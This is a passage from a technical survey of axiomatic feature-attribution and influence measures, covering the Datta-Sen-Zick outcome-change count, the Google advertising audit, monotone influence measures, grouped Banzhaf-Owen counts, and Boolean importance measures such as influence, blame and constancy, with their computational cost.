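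The symmetry axiom is a stronger requirement when a feature's values are ordered, because it covers every permutation, including one that swaps the age bands 18–24 and 35–44 and leaves 55–64 in place. Someone might accept only that attributions should not change when the order is reversed. With three bands, this weaker axiom no longer forces every attribution to zero. For example, a method could add the outputs for the two outer bands, subtract twice the output for the middle band, and sum the result over all combinations of the other features. This method is additive, gives zero to dummies and does not change when the order is reversed. But it also gives zero to any effect that rises by equal steps from band to band, which is the simplest effect a user would want to see. Any other weights that satisfy the axioms would do the same, because adding such an effect to its reversal always gives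 a constant.

The conflict matters in practice for anyone building global attributions from local ones. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) defines a signed local measure as a person's classification minus the expected classification after a random draw replaces one feature. Under the AND rule, with all four kinds of applicant equally common, income gets $+\tfrac12$ for the applicant with both properties and $-\tfrac12$ for the applicant with only a clean record. It gets 0 for the other two, who lack a clean record and would be rejected whatever their income. The average over all applicants is zero.

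SHAP has the same property. For the applicants $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, the attributions to income are $3/8$, $1/8$, $-3/8$ and $-1/8$, which sum to zero. The average is zero for every model and every distribution of inputs, because learning a feature's value does not change the expected prediction on average. Getting a useful global number requires discarding the signs before averaging. Datta, Sen and Zick use the probability that replacing the feature changes the person's classification, which averages $1/4$ for income here. This measure is again not additive over models.

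It is hard to defend requiring a local attribution to stay the same when only the function is recoded, because readers need the attribution's sign to know the direction of a feature's influence. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, instead require that reflecting the data along a feature change the sign of its attribution but not its size. In their measure, each other point in the dataset contributes its difference from the explained point $x$, multiplied by a nonnegative weight that depends on distance, and by $+1$ if the two points have the same label or $-1$ if they do not. Suppose an approved applicant has income 1 and the only other applicant, whom the bank refused, has income 0. With weight $\alpha$, income gets $(0-1)\cdot\alpha\cdot(-1)=\alpha$. After the values are swapped, it gets $(1-0)\cdot\alpha\cdot(-1)=-\alpha$.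 The negative sign indicates that a lower value of the recoded feature favours approval, which is the same fact in the new coding.

Additivity and the dummy axiom impose this reversal of sign on any method for two-valued features. Which axiom to give up therefore depends on what the attribution should measure. If it should measure how much a feature matters, the sign is unwanted and additivity must be given up. Additivity can stay if the attribution should show the direction in which a feature pushes one prediction, but recoding should then either reverse the sign or apply to the input and baseline as well.

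Datta and colleagues wrote that additivity "fails to capture a satisfactory notion of influence" in their setting and replaced it, which suits their global question. In the 2016 paper, two of the four authors returned to the Shapley value with a different collaborator and dropped state symmetry from their axioms. They still object to additivity, because multiplying the measured quantity by a constant would multiply the attributions by the same constant, which they find difficult to justify. They instead justify the Shapley value with a theorem by H. Peyton Young that uses symmetry, completeness and a monotonicity condition on marginal contributions. Their objection to additivity is weak, since expressing a probability as a percentage multiplies it by 100, and most users would expect the attributions to be multiplied by 100 too. The Shapley value is also still additive over games, whichever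 axioms one uses to derive it.

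## Counting outcome changes instead of adding functions

Datta and colleagues kept symmetry and the dummy axiom but replaced additivity with a rule about combining sets of observations. The only measure that satisfies these axioms, up to a constant factor, is the count of outcome changes from the previous section.

### The disjoint union axiom

The new rule applies only to binary classifiers. Let $W$ be the set of profiles in the dataset that the model approves and $L$ the set that it refuses, and write $\phi_i(W,L)$ for the attribution of feature $i$. If $L$ splits into two parts $L'$ and $L''$ that do not overlap, the disjoint union axiom requires

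$$\phi_i(W,L'\cup L'')=\phi_i(W,L')+\phi_i(W,L'').$$

The same must hold when $W$ splits into two parts. Suppose an auditor has one list of approved applicants and two separate lists of refused ones. She can compare the approved list with each refused list and add the two results, or merge the refused lists and make one comparison. The axiom requires both methods to give the same number.

Additivity combines two functions on the same profiles. If one rule refuses an applicant and another approves her, the sum of the two rules approves her, so her outcome under the first rule changes. Disjoint union adds profiles to the dataset without changing anyone's outcome. The disjoint union axiom therefore relates datasets of different sizes, and it places no real constraint on a method that handles only complete datasets. Datta and colleagues modelled it on an axiom that the game theorist Ehud Lehrer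 used in 1988 to characterise the Banzhaf value.

### Why only a count remains

The paper's Theorem 2.8 states that a measure satisfies symmetry, the dummy axiom and disjoint union exactly when it is a constant multiple of

$$\chi_i=\sum_{a\in B}\;\sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},b)\in B}\bigl|v(a_{-i},b)-v(a)\bigr|.$$

The sum counts how often the outcome changes when feature $i$ of each profile $a$ in the dataset $B$ is changed to every other state for which the dataset has a matching profile. Each pair of matching profiles with different outcomes counts twice, once from each profile.

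To prove uniqueness, group the profiles by the values $c$ of all features except $i$. Let $W_c$ and $L_c$ be the approved and refused profiles in group $c$. Repeated use of disjoint union gives

$$\phi_i(W,L)=\sum_{c}\sum_{c'}\phi_i(W_c,L_{c'}).$$

Most of these terms are zero. If $c\neq c'$, the small dataset in that term contains approved profiles from one group and refused profiles from another. Two profiles that differ only in feature $i$ belong to the same group, so they have the same outcome. Feature $i$ is therefore a dummy, and the term is zero.

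In the remaining terms, all profiles share the same values of the other features. State symmetry lets us permute the states of $i$, so only the numbers $w=|W_c|$ and $l=|L_c|$ can matter. It also lets us permute the states of the other features, so the choice of group doesn't matter either. The term is therefore some function $g(w,l)$. By disjoint union, $g(w+w',l)=g(w,l)+g(w',l)$, and likewise for $l$. Adding profiles one at a time then gives $g(w,l)=wl\,g(1,1)$, and hence

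$$\phi_i(W,L)=g(1,1)\sum_c |W_c|\,|L_c|.$$

The sum of wins times losses is half of $\chi_i$, because $\chi_i$ counts each pair twice. Feature symmetry makes the constant the same for all features. Conversely, $\chi$ gives zero to dummy features, does not depend on names, and satisfies disjoint union because the product $wl$ is additive in each factor.

The proof works for any dataset, however incomplete, whereas the impossibility proof fails for some. Dividing $\chi_i$ by the number of profiles gives a convenient average that no longer satisfies disjoint union. Take a single feature with three states, one approved and two refused. The count is 4 and the average is 4/3. If the data contain the approved state and only one of the refused states, the count is 2 and the average is 1. Adding the values for the two refused states gives the correct total for the counts, $2+2=4$, but not for the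 averages, since $1+1$ is not $4/3$. The average can still be used to compare features within one dataset, because it divides every count by the same number.

### AND, XOR and the failure of additivity

Under the AND rule, income changes the outcome only for applicants with a clean record. That group has one approved and one refused profile, so its product is 1. The group without a clean record has no approved profiles, so its product is 0. The count for income is therefore 2, or 1/2 after dividing by the four profiles. The XOR rule approves applicants with exactly one of the two properties. Each group then has one approved and one refused profile, so the count is 4, or 1 after dividing.

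XOR is the sum of two rules that each approve one profile, $x_1(1-x_2)$ and $(1-x_1)x_2$. Income scores 2 under each rule and 4 under XOR, so the count is additive in this case. Income also scores 2 under each of the rules $x_1x_2$ and $(1-x_1)x_2$, but it scores 0 under their sum, $x_2$. For applicants with a clean record, income raises the output of one rule and lowers the output of the other by the same amount. These changes cancel when the rules are added, but the count uses absolute values, so each change still adds to the score under its own rule.

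Since $|s+t|\le|s|+|t|$, the count for a sum of rules cannot exceed the sum of their counts. It is smaller whenever a feature changes the two rules' outputs in opposite directions for the same applicants.

### How the count differs from the Banzhaf index

Datta and colleagues write that their measure equals the raw Banzhaf index when the data are complete and every feature has two states. The raw index is the sum of a player's marginal contributions, before division by $2^{d-1}$. For income under AND, the raw index is 1, because adding income turns a refusal into an approval for one set of other features. Datta and colleagues' measure is 2, because it also counts the change back to a refusal when income is lost. Davila-Pena and colleagues include this factor of two explicitly in a 2025 proof, although their text also equates the measure with the raw index.

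The signs cause a bigger discrepancy. Under XOR, upward and downward changes cancel in the Banzhaf index, so it is 0 while the count is 4. Apart from the factor of two, the measures agree only for monotone functions, such as ordinary voting games. Datta and colleagues present Theorem 2.8 as an alternative axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value, but it characterises a different measure for games in general.

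### When a larger weight lowers influence

A linear classifier approves an input $x$ if $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d\ge q$, where the $w_i$ are weights and $q$ is a threshold. If the features are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the count of outcome changes becomes an integral, which gives the probability that replacing one feature with a new random value changes the outcome.

Within a single classifier, a feature with a larger weight in absolute value never has less influence under this measure than one with a smaller weight. For positive weights, Datta and colleagues prove this by swapping coordinates. The swaps preserve volume and match each case where the feature with the smaller weight changes the outcome to a distinct case where the feature with the larger weight does. The result extends to negative weights because replacing $x_i$ by $1-x_i$ makes the weight positive and leaves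 the influence unchanged.

Comparisons between classifiers can go the other way. Take one feature and the rule $wx\ge q$ with $0<q<w$. The model refuses a fraction $q/w$ of inputs and approves the rest, so

$$\chi_1=2\,\frac{q}{w}\Bigl(1-\frac{q}{w}\Bigr).$$

The influence is largest when half of all inputs pass, at $w=2q$. The paper prints this relation as $q=2w$, which contradicts its assumption that $w>q$. With $q=1$, the influence is 0.32 at $w=1.25$, rises to 0.5 at $w=2$, and falls to 0.18 at $w=10$. At $w=10$ the model approves 90% of inputs, so a random change in the feature rarely matters. This is reasonable for a measure of how often a feature decides outcomes, but it means the measure cannot substitute for the size of a coefficient, even in a model with one feature.

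### The Google advertising study

Datta and colleagues tested the measure on the ads that Google showed to simulated users, each with one of the 12 combinations of gender, age band and language described earlier. In each round, the researchers launched 12 fresh browsers on the same machine, assigned profiles at random, and collected the ads on the BBC News page over ten reloads. A hundred rounds gave 1,200 simulated users and 32,451 ads, 763 of them distinct. To reduce noise, the researchers analyzed only the 55 ads that appeared more than 100 times.

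The output for each profile is a list of 55 frequencies rather than a 0 or a 1, so the researchers replaced the absolute difference in $\chi_i$ with the cosine distance, which is zero when two profiles saw the ads in the same proportions. This version also follows from adjusted axioms, with an extra condition that fixes the influence for a dataset of two profiles. The influences were 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language, and the researchers concluded that no setting strongly influenced the ads overall.

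For single ads, the output was the share of the ad's appearances that went to each profile. Language had the highest influence, 0.167, on an ad in Spanish, which only browsers set to Spanish received. Gender's influence on any ad was at most 0.07, and age's was at most 0.066.

The value 0.167 is 1/6, the highest average score a two-valued feature can have over the 12 profiles. The 12 shares sum to 1. Switching the language setting pairs each profile with another, and the difference within a pair is at most the sum of its two shares. Each pair counts twice, once for each profile, so the total is at most 2 and the average is at most 2/12. An ad that goes only to Spanish profiles reaches this limit.

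The study shows that the measure can detect a real effect using only the system's outputs. Random assignment also makes it reasonable to attribute a clear difference to the settings. But anybody would have expected the clear difference the study found, and the researchers call the results "illustrative rather than informative".

The smaller numbers are hard to interpret. Distances are never negative, so chance differences between profiles add up instead of cancelling, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the measure would be if the settings had no effect. The average influence across the 55 ads was 0.032 for gender, 0.032 for age and 0.033 for language. We would expect such similar values if most of the variation were chance. The study therefore gives little evidence for or against discrimination by gender or age. It also covers only one website, and it counts displays rather than clicks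 because simulated users do not click on ads.

### Influence of a state

The previous section gave an example of an additive attribution for states, the average output with a given state minus the average output overall. Datta and colleagues use this difference to define the influence of feature $i$ being in state $b$:

$$\zeta_{i,b}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\bigl[v(a_{-i},b)-v(a)\bigr].$$

For a rule that approves only the youngest of three age bands, the influence is $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ for the youngest band and $-\tfrac13$ for each of the others.

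The singleton functions $u_a$ from the impossibility proof, which approve one profile each, show why additivity is now possible. An attribution for a whole feature had to give the same number to every $u_a$. An attribution for a state can use two numbers: $x$ if the approved profile has state $b$, and $y$ if it has another state. Now add the singleton functions for all $k$ states of feature $i$, holding the other features fixed. The sum ignores feature $i$, so the dummy axiom requires

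$$x+(k-1)y=0.$$

This equation has nonzero solutions, such as $x=k-1$ and $y=-1$, and additivity extends each of them to a multiple of $\zeta$. For a whole feature, $x$ and $y$ had to be equal, so the equation became $kx=0$.

The argument assumes that if any feature's states are renamed, each state keeps its attribution under its new name. The paper's appendix claims uniqueness from a weaker form of symmetry, in which two states get equal influence if they always lead to the same output, but this does not guarantee uniqueness. With two-valued features, for example, one could give the Shapley value to the state 1 and its negative to the state 0 and still satisfy all the axioms in the appendix.

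Renaming the other features' states rules out the Shapley value, because its weights depend on how many of those features are present. The appendix concludes from its theorem that the Shapley value has no natural extension to general classification, but that conclusion holds only if one accepts the stronger symmetry requirement.

### Data with few comparable pairs

The count needs pairs of profiles that differ in exactly one feature, and many datasets have none. Sliwinski and colleagues applied it to 12,156 greyscale photographs of happy and sad faces, with each of the 2,304 pixels as a feature. No two photographs differed in just one pixel, so every pixel's count was zero.

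Ordinary tables have the same problem on a smaller scale. Thirty two-valued features give about a billion possible profiles. If a dataset contains a million of them, chosen at random, the chance that it also contains a given profile's partner for a given feature is about one in a thousand.

Any formula that fixes this must give up the dummy axiom because, as explained in the previous section, that axiom forces every attribution to zero when there are no comparable pairs.

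One solution is to query the model for the missing profiles. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) does this with average unary QII, Datta, Sen and Zick's measure of the probability that redrawing one feature changes the output. For two-valued features with all profiles equally likely, this is half the count divided by the number of profiles, because the new value equals the old one half the time. Under XOR, for example, income gets 1/2.

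This requires access to the model, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also produce impossible inputs. Sliwinski and colleagues give the example of medical data, where the inputs might include records of pregnant men.

### Explaining one data point from the data alone

Sliwinski and colleagues work only with labelled data and explain one point $x$ at a time. The previous section described their monotone influence measures in words. The formula is

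$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}(y-x)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,s(x,y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the distance weight and $s(x,y)=\pm1$ shows whether the labels agree. The result is a list of attributions that, taken as a direction, points towards data with the same label as $x$ and away from data with the other label.

Sliwinski and colleagues prove that these are the only measures satisfying six axioms. Shifting all the data must not change the attributions, and rotating or reflecting the data must rotate or reflect the attributions in the same way. The attributions must vary continuously with the data and stay the same if the two labels are swapped. If the labels are random, the expected attributions must be zero.

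The sixth axiom, monotonicity, concerns new observations. Suppose a bank refused an applicant, possibly because of her age. Finding an older applicant whom the bank also refused must not weaken the evidence that age was the reason, and finding an older applicant whom it approved must not strengthen it.

The main step of the proof shows that a new observation $y$ can change the attributions only along the line from $x$ to $y$. If they changed in any other direction, one could rotate the data so that $y$ had a higher value of some feature than $x$ but that feature's attribution moved the wrong way, violating monotonicity. Each observation therefore contributes separately, much as under disjoint union.

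The method gave usable results on the photographs, where the count had given only zeros. For one smiling face, it identified a bright mouth with dark corners as a reason for the label "happy". It produced nothing meaningful for a tilted face, which was unlike most others in the dataset.

The list does not include the dummy axiom for models, so a feature can get a positive attribution even if the model ignores it. Suppose a bank looks only at income, and the data contain one approved applicant with an income and a clean record and one refused applicant with neither. For the approved applicant, income and record get the same positive attribution.

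Something similar happened with a risk score that the Chicago police calculated for people with arrest records. The score's formula does not use race or the date of last contact with the police. For one person, the method still gave 38.6 to race and 45.3 to last contact, and only 22.1 to narcotics arrests, which the formula does use. Sliwinski and colleagues say race received this value because it correlates with other inputs, but acknowledge that only access to the algorithm could establish whether race was itself an input. Their method describes patterns in the labelled data, so it cannot by itself show what a model uses.

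The rotation axiom is also questionable for tabular data. Rotating a dataset of ages and incomes mixes years with dollars, and the distances in the formula depend on the units chosen for each. The axiom is easier to accept when all features share a scale, as pixels do.

### Features that depend on one another

Davila-Pena and colleagues apply the same count to a restricted set of profiles. They first group features that depend on one another, such as age and dementia. To measure a feature in one group, they count outcome changes only among profiles in which every other group follows its expected pattern. For two positively related binary features, the expected pattern is that both are 0 or both are 1.

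The idea comes from the Banzhaf-Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1981 for games whose players belong to fixed alliances. It averages a player's marginal contributions over sets in which each other alliance is either wholly present or wholly absent, while the player's own allies can join individually. On complete binary data with positive dependence, the new measure divided by the number of remaining profiles equals the Banzhaf-Owen value. As with the original count, this equality holds only if adding players never lowers the game's value.

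Two more axioms make the measure unique up to a constant. Under the first, a feature's attribution does not change when another member is moved out of its group, so one can remove the other members one by one until the feature is alone. The second then lets one discard all profiles that break another group's pattern and treat the remaining data as ungrouped, so Theorem 2.8 applies. The second axiom comes close to assuming the result, because it prescribes which records to discard.

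A worked example with 20 COVID-19 patients from Galicia shows how much a count can depend on the discarded records. The outcome is 1 if the patient went to hospital or died. Without groups, the counts are 4 for age over 60, 4 for dementia, 14 for respiratory disease, 2 for cancer and 6 for diabetes. When age and dementia form a group, the count for diabetes falls to 2 and the others stay the same.

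Grouping age with dementia lowers the score for diabetes from 6 to 2 because it removes four of the six outcome changes. Those changes came from the only four patients, out of 20, who were either over 60 without dementia or under 60 with it. These patients form two pairs, and the patients in each pair differ only in diabetes and outcome. This explanation is simpler than the one Davila-Pena and colleagues suggest, which is that age and dementia together may capture more of the variation in outcomes. The decision to group depends on tests with p-values of 0.025 and 0.011, so diabetes scores 2 at the 5% significance level and 6 at the 1% level.

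The same paper's analysis of car crashes shows one way a zero can mislead. One classifier, a support vector machine, predicted survival for all 17,565 people, although 777 of them died. No feature could change its prediction, so every feature got zero. The zeros are correct for the model, but they do not describe what makes crashes fatal.

Airbag activation scored zero with every classifier and every grouping, and Davila-Pena and colleagues conclude that it appears to have no influence. But the data also contain the two airbag features from the previous section. Perhaps few or no records differ only in activation, in which case the count would be zero or close to it even for a model that relied heavily on activation.

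## Importance measures for Boolean functions that treat true and false alike

Missing profiles are not a problem when the whole function is known, as it is for a logical formula, an electronic circuit or a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs. Researchers have proposed many measures of how much one variable matters to such a function. Harder and colleagues give one set of axioms that covers several of these measures.

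### The axioms

An importance value function assigns a number $\mathcal I_x(f)$ to each variable $x$ of each Boolean function $f$. It is a global attribution and uses no baseline. Write $\bar x$ for the negation $1-x$. The axioms are:

- Every importance lies between 0 and 1.
- The dummy axiom, feature symmetry and state symmetry hold, as in the 2015 impossibility theorem.
- A variable that alone determines the output has importance 1, whether the function is $x$ or $\bar x$ (the dictator axiom).
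- If a sub-rule has more control over one function than over another, its variables are at least as important in the first function.

Suppose $f$ and $h$ both contain a sub-rule $g$, use $g$'s variables nowhere else, and never switch from 1 to 0 when $g$ switches from 0 to 1. In the last axiom, $g$ has at least as much "control" over $f$ as over $h$ if, when $g=1$, $f$ is 1 wherever $h$ is, and when $g=0$, $f$ is 0 wherever $h$ is. For example, income is at least as important to a bank that requires only income and a clean record as to one that also requires collateral.

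Let $f$ be a rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Any measure that satisfies this axiom and the others ranks the variables of $f$ by the absolute size of their weights, though ties are possible. To see why, take two variables $x$ and $y$ with weights $w_x\ge w_y\ge 0$, and let $h$ be $f$ with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Then $x$ has at least as much control over $f$ as over $h$, so $\mathcal I_x(f)\ge\mathcal I_x(h)$. Renaming the variables gives $\mathcal I_x(h)=\mathcal I_y(f)$, and therefore $\mathcal I_x(f)\ge\mathcal I_y(f)$. Negating an input flips the sign of its weight without changing any importance, so the same argument covers negative weights.

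As noted earlier, the dictator and dummy axioms together rule out full additivity:

$$2=\mathcal I_x(x)+\mathcal I_x(\bar x)=\mathcal I_x(x+\bar x)=\mathcal I_x(1)=0.$$

### Influence and the averaging rule

Influence, the probability that flipping a variable changes the output, satisfies all these axioms. Harder and colleagues derive it from a rule weaker than additivity.

Let $f_{z=0}$ and $f_{z=1}$ be the functions that remain after fixing another variable $z$ at 0 or 1. These are called the cofactors of $f$. The averaging rule, which the paper calls cofactor-additivity, requires for every $z\neq x$ that

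$$\mathcal I_x(f)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal I_x(f_{z=0})+\tfrac12\,\mathcal I_x(f_{z=1}).$$

If half of all applicants have a clean record, the importance of income is the average of its importance among applicants with a clean record and its importance among those without one.

The paper's Theorem 4 states that influence is the only measure that satisfies the dummy axiom, the dictator axiom and the averaging rule. Influence satisfies the first two, and it satisfies the averaging rule because $z$ is 0 in half of all inputs and 1 in the other half.

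For the converse, apply the averaging rule to every variable except $x$, one after another. With $n$ variables this gives

$$\mathcal I_x(f)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_u \mathcal I_x(f_u),$$

where $u$ runs over all settings of the other variables. Each $f_u$ can depend only on $x$, so it must be $x$, $\bar x$, the constant 0 or the constant 1. The dictator axiom gives importance 1 to $x$ in the first two cases, and the dummy axiom gives 0 in the other two. The sum therefore counts the settings in which flipping $x$ changes the output, and dividing by $2^{n-1}$ gives the influence.

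Suppose a bank requires income plus either a clean record or collateral. For applicants with a clean record, income alone decides, so its importance is 1. For the others, the bank requires both income and collateral, so the importance of income, averaged over collateral, is 1/2. The overall importance of income is the average of these two values, 3/4.

The dictator axiom gives the same value to $x$ and $\bar x$, so the proof does not use state symmetry as a separate axiom. It does not use feature symmetry as one either. If the dictator axiom gave $-1$ to $\bar x$ instead, the same proof would produce the signed Banzhaf value, which is also compatible with the averaging rule.

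The rule's equal weights can also be derived by starting with arbitrary fixed weights $\alpha_z$ and $\beta_z$ for the cofactors $f_{z=0}$ and $f_{z=1}$. Applied to the function $x$, the rule gives $\alpha_z+\beta_z=1$. The importance of $x$ is $\beta_z$ in $xz$ and $\alpha_z$ in $x\bar z$, and state symmetry makes these equal, so both weights are 1/2. This step depends on treating the two values of $z$ as equally common. If 80% of applicants have a clean record, income decides the outcome for those 80% under the rule "income and a clean record", but only for the other 20% under "income and no clean record". Someone who wants importance to reflect the actual population would reject state symmetry here.

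### Why averaging avoids the collapse to zero

The averaging rule is a restricted form of additivity. For any variable $z$, a function splits into two parts,

$$f=\bar z f_{z=0}+z f_{z=1},$$

and at most one part is 1 at any input. Together with the dummy axiom, the averaging rule makes the importance of $x$ in $f$ the sum of its importances in the two parts. We may therefore add importances for $x$ when some other variable separates the functions being added.

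The proof that every attribution is zero adds functions that only $x$ itself separates, such as $x_1x_2$ and $(1-x_1)x_2$ for income. The averaging rule does not apply to such a sum, so income can have positive influence in both functions and none in their sum, $x_2$. The clean record $x_2$ separates the two parts of XOR, $x_1(1-x_2)$ and $(1-x_1)x_2$, so the rule applies there and the count of outcome changes was additive.

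The uniqueness result depends on the output being 0 or 1. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) considers monotone functions with outputs anywhere between 0 and 1, and distinguishes the average absolute change in output from the average squared change. These are equal for Boolean functions, but if the function is the average of ten inputs, the absolute version gives each input 1/10 and the squared version gives 1/100. Both versions satisfy the dummy axiom, the dictator axiom and the averaging rule, so these conditions don't determine a single measure for a model that outputs a probability.

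### Turning the function into a game

One can also keep the Shapley or Banzhaf value, including its additivity over games, and change how the function is turned into a game. The simplest method sets the variables in a coalition to 1 and all others to 0. This is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of zeros, so it violates state symmetry.

Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, give the example $x_1\wedge(x_2\vee\bar x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Its Shapley values are $5/6$, $1/3$ and $-1/6$. Recoding $x_3$ so that $\bar x_3$ becomes $x_3$ changes all three values, to $2/3$, $1/6$ and $1/6$, although the function still describes the same decisions.

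A nonlinear mapping can avoid this. Harder and colleagues list conditions on the game that match their axioms for importance. For instance, every variable's marginal contributions must lie between 0 and 1, and negating an input must not change the game. If the game meets these conditions, any average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size satisfies the axioms. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both such averages.

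Under such a mapping, $x$ and $\bar x$ each produce a game in which the variable always contributes 1. The variable contributes 2 in the sum of these games, but 0 in the game for the constant function $x+\bar x=1$. As with the variance games described earlier, additivity over games does not imply additivity over functions.

### The dominating mapping

The dominating mapping gives a coalition the value 1 if some assignment to its variables makes the output 1 regardless of the other variables, and the value 0 otherwise.

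The function $f=x\vee(y\oplus z)$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, describes a lamp with an override $x$ and two stairway switches $y$ and $z$. The lamp is on if the override is on or exactly one stairway switch is up. The override can force the lamp on by itself, but the stairway switches can do so only together. A coalition therefore has value 1 if it contains $x$ or both $y$ and $z$.

Adding $x$ raises the value for three of the four subsets of $\{y,z\}$, all except the full set, so its Banzhaf value is 0.75. Adding $y$ raises the value only for the subset $\{z\}$, so $y$ has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, as does $z$ by symmetry. The Shapley values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

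If the function is negated, an output of 1 means the lamp is off. To guarantee this, a coalition must switch the override off and put both stairway switches in the same position. Only the coalition of all three variables can do that, so each variable has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, and the clear ranking becomes a tie. The axioms require a measure to ignore how the inputs are coded, but they allow it to treat the two outputs differently. Harder and colleagues call such a measure biased, and suggest that it suits tasks such as assigning responsibility for the violation of a specification. For a loan model, asking which features can secure an approval could likewise give a different answer from asking which can cause a refusal.

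The order of moves also matters. The rectifying mapping lets a coalition choose its values after seeing those of the others. One stairway switch is then enough to turn the lamp on, because whoever controls it can respond to the other switch's position. For both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, this mapping gives a function the same importances as the dominating mapping gives its negation. This is because a coalition that moves first can force the lamp on exactly when the remaining variables cannot then switch it off.

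For monotone functions, these distinctions disappear if one uses the Banzhaf value, and the dominating and rectifying mappings both reproduce influence. This is because the best way to obtain an output of 1 is to set every variable one controls to 1, whatever values the other variables take.

### Blame and constancy

Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern and Orna Kupferman introduced blame, which gives a variable $x$ partial credit when flipping it would change the output only after other variables are flipped. For each input, let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables that must be flipped, without changing the output, before flipping $x$ would change it. The credit can be $1/2^k$, or 0 if no such set of flips exists. The blame of $x$ is its average credit over all inputs.

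For $x\vee y$, the variable $x$ is decisive at both inputs with $y=0$, so it gets full credit at each. At $(1,1)$ it becomes decisive after one flip and gets 1/2. At $(0,1)$ it gets nothing, because flipping $y$ would change the output. The blame of $x$ is the average over the four inputs, 5/8, while its influence is 1/2. Blame would equal influence if $x$ got credit only when no flips are needed ($k=0$).

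Blame can reverse the order of two variables when a rule gains an unrelated alternative. Harder and colleagues give a four-variable function, with credit $1/(k+1)$, in which one variable scores 0.630 and another 0.719. Adding "or $z$", where $z$ is a new variable, changes the scores to 0.480 and 0.469. This is a serious drawback when building a large rule from smaller ones. Their modified version of blame drops the requirement that the preparatory flips leave the output unchanged. With credit $1/2^k$, this version preserves the order and gives $x$ a score of 3/4 in $x\vee y$.

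Peter Hammer, Alexander Kogan and Uriel Rothblum score a set of variables by how close to constant the function becomes, on average, when those variables are fixed at random values. If a function outputs 1 with probability $p$, one measure of its constancy is $4(p-\tfrac12)^2$, which is 0 for a balanced function and 1 for a constant one. For $x\vee y$, the resulting game has value 1/4 for the empty set, 1/2 for either variable alone and 1 for both. Adding $x$ to the empty set raises the value by 1/4, and adding it to $\{y\}$ raises it by 1/2, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 3/8. Harder and colleagues prove that the resulting importance measure satisfies all their axioms, but leave open whether the same is true for other measures of constancy.

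### One set of axioms, several rankings

The table compares four measures that satisfy all the axioms. Blame uses a credit of $1/2^k$, constancy uses the squared formula above, and the measures in the last two rows use the Banzhaf value.

| Measure | $x$ in $x\vee y$ | $x$ in $x\oplus y$ | $x$ in $x\vee(y\oplus z)$ | $y$ in $x\vee(y\oplus z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
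| Blame | 5/8 | 1 | 5/8 | 11/16 |
| Dominating mapping | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Constancy | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

On XOR, influence and blame give $x$ the maximum score because flipping $x$ always changes the output. The dominating mapping gives it 1/2 because neither variable can force the output alone. The axioms also allow a score of zero. A measure that counts only how much fixing $x$ on its own increases constancy gives $x$ zero, because the output remains balanced.

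The measures also order the variables differently. For the lamp, influence ranks the override equal to the stairway switches, blame ranks it below them, and the other two measures rank it above them. Whether one variable matters more than another can therefore depend entirely on the measure, even when all the measures satisfy the same reasonable axioms.

Adding the averaging rule would rule out the alternatives to influence, but the rule is unsuitable for some purposes. On XOR, fixing $y$ leaves a function that depends only on $x$, so averaging must give $x$ an importance of 1. Someone interested in how well $x$ determines the output when $y$ is unknown has good reason to reject that value. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls variable importance inherently subjective and warns that a set of axioms may suit only particular objectives.

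There is even less agreement about how to define the influence of a group of variables. Biswas and Sarkar (2023), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, count four definitions and add a fifth. The original definition, by Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial, is the probability that the output remains undetermined after all variables outside the group are set at random. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* compares this with the average change in output when the whole group switches from 0 to 1. For the two variables of XOR as a group, the original definition gives 1 and the average change is 0.

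### The cost of computing them

Computing a variable's influence exactly means counting the inputs at which flipping the variable changes the output. For general formulas, computing influence or the Shapley value is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. No known algorithm computes either in polynomial time.

Modern counting programs nevertheless handle some large cases. Harder and colleagues timed how long it took to compute each measure for a single variable on circuit benchmarks. Influence took 0.23 seconds on a circuit with 1,072 variables. Blame, even with the faster of two methods, took 3.6 seconds with 26 variables and 51 minutes with 45. It exceeded the one-hour limit with 156. The game for the dominating mapping took 1.8 seconds on the 156-variable circuit, after 54 seconds building a binary decision diagram, a compact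 graph of the function. Building the diagram took over an hour for the circuits with 352 or more variables.

Kara and colleagues relate computing the Shapley value to counting satisfying assignments when the function itself serves as the game. The Banzhaf value requires only the total numbers of satisfying assignments with $x_i=1$ and with $x_i=0$. The Shapley value requires separate counts for each number $k$ of variables set to 1, because its weights depend on coalition size. To obtain these counts, one can replace every variable by an "or" of $\ell$ new copies. Each satisfying assignment with $k$ ones then corresponds to $(2^\ell-1)^k$ satisfying assignments of the new function. Counting the total for $n+1$ different values of $\ell$ gives enough linear equations to recover the count for every $k$. There is also a reduction from counting to computing Shapley values, so the two problems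 are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, for classes of functions closed under this replacement.

*Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Shapley and Banzhaf values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and ordered binary decision diagrams, even when each player takes part only with a given probability.

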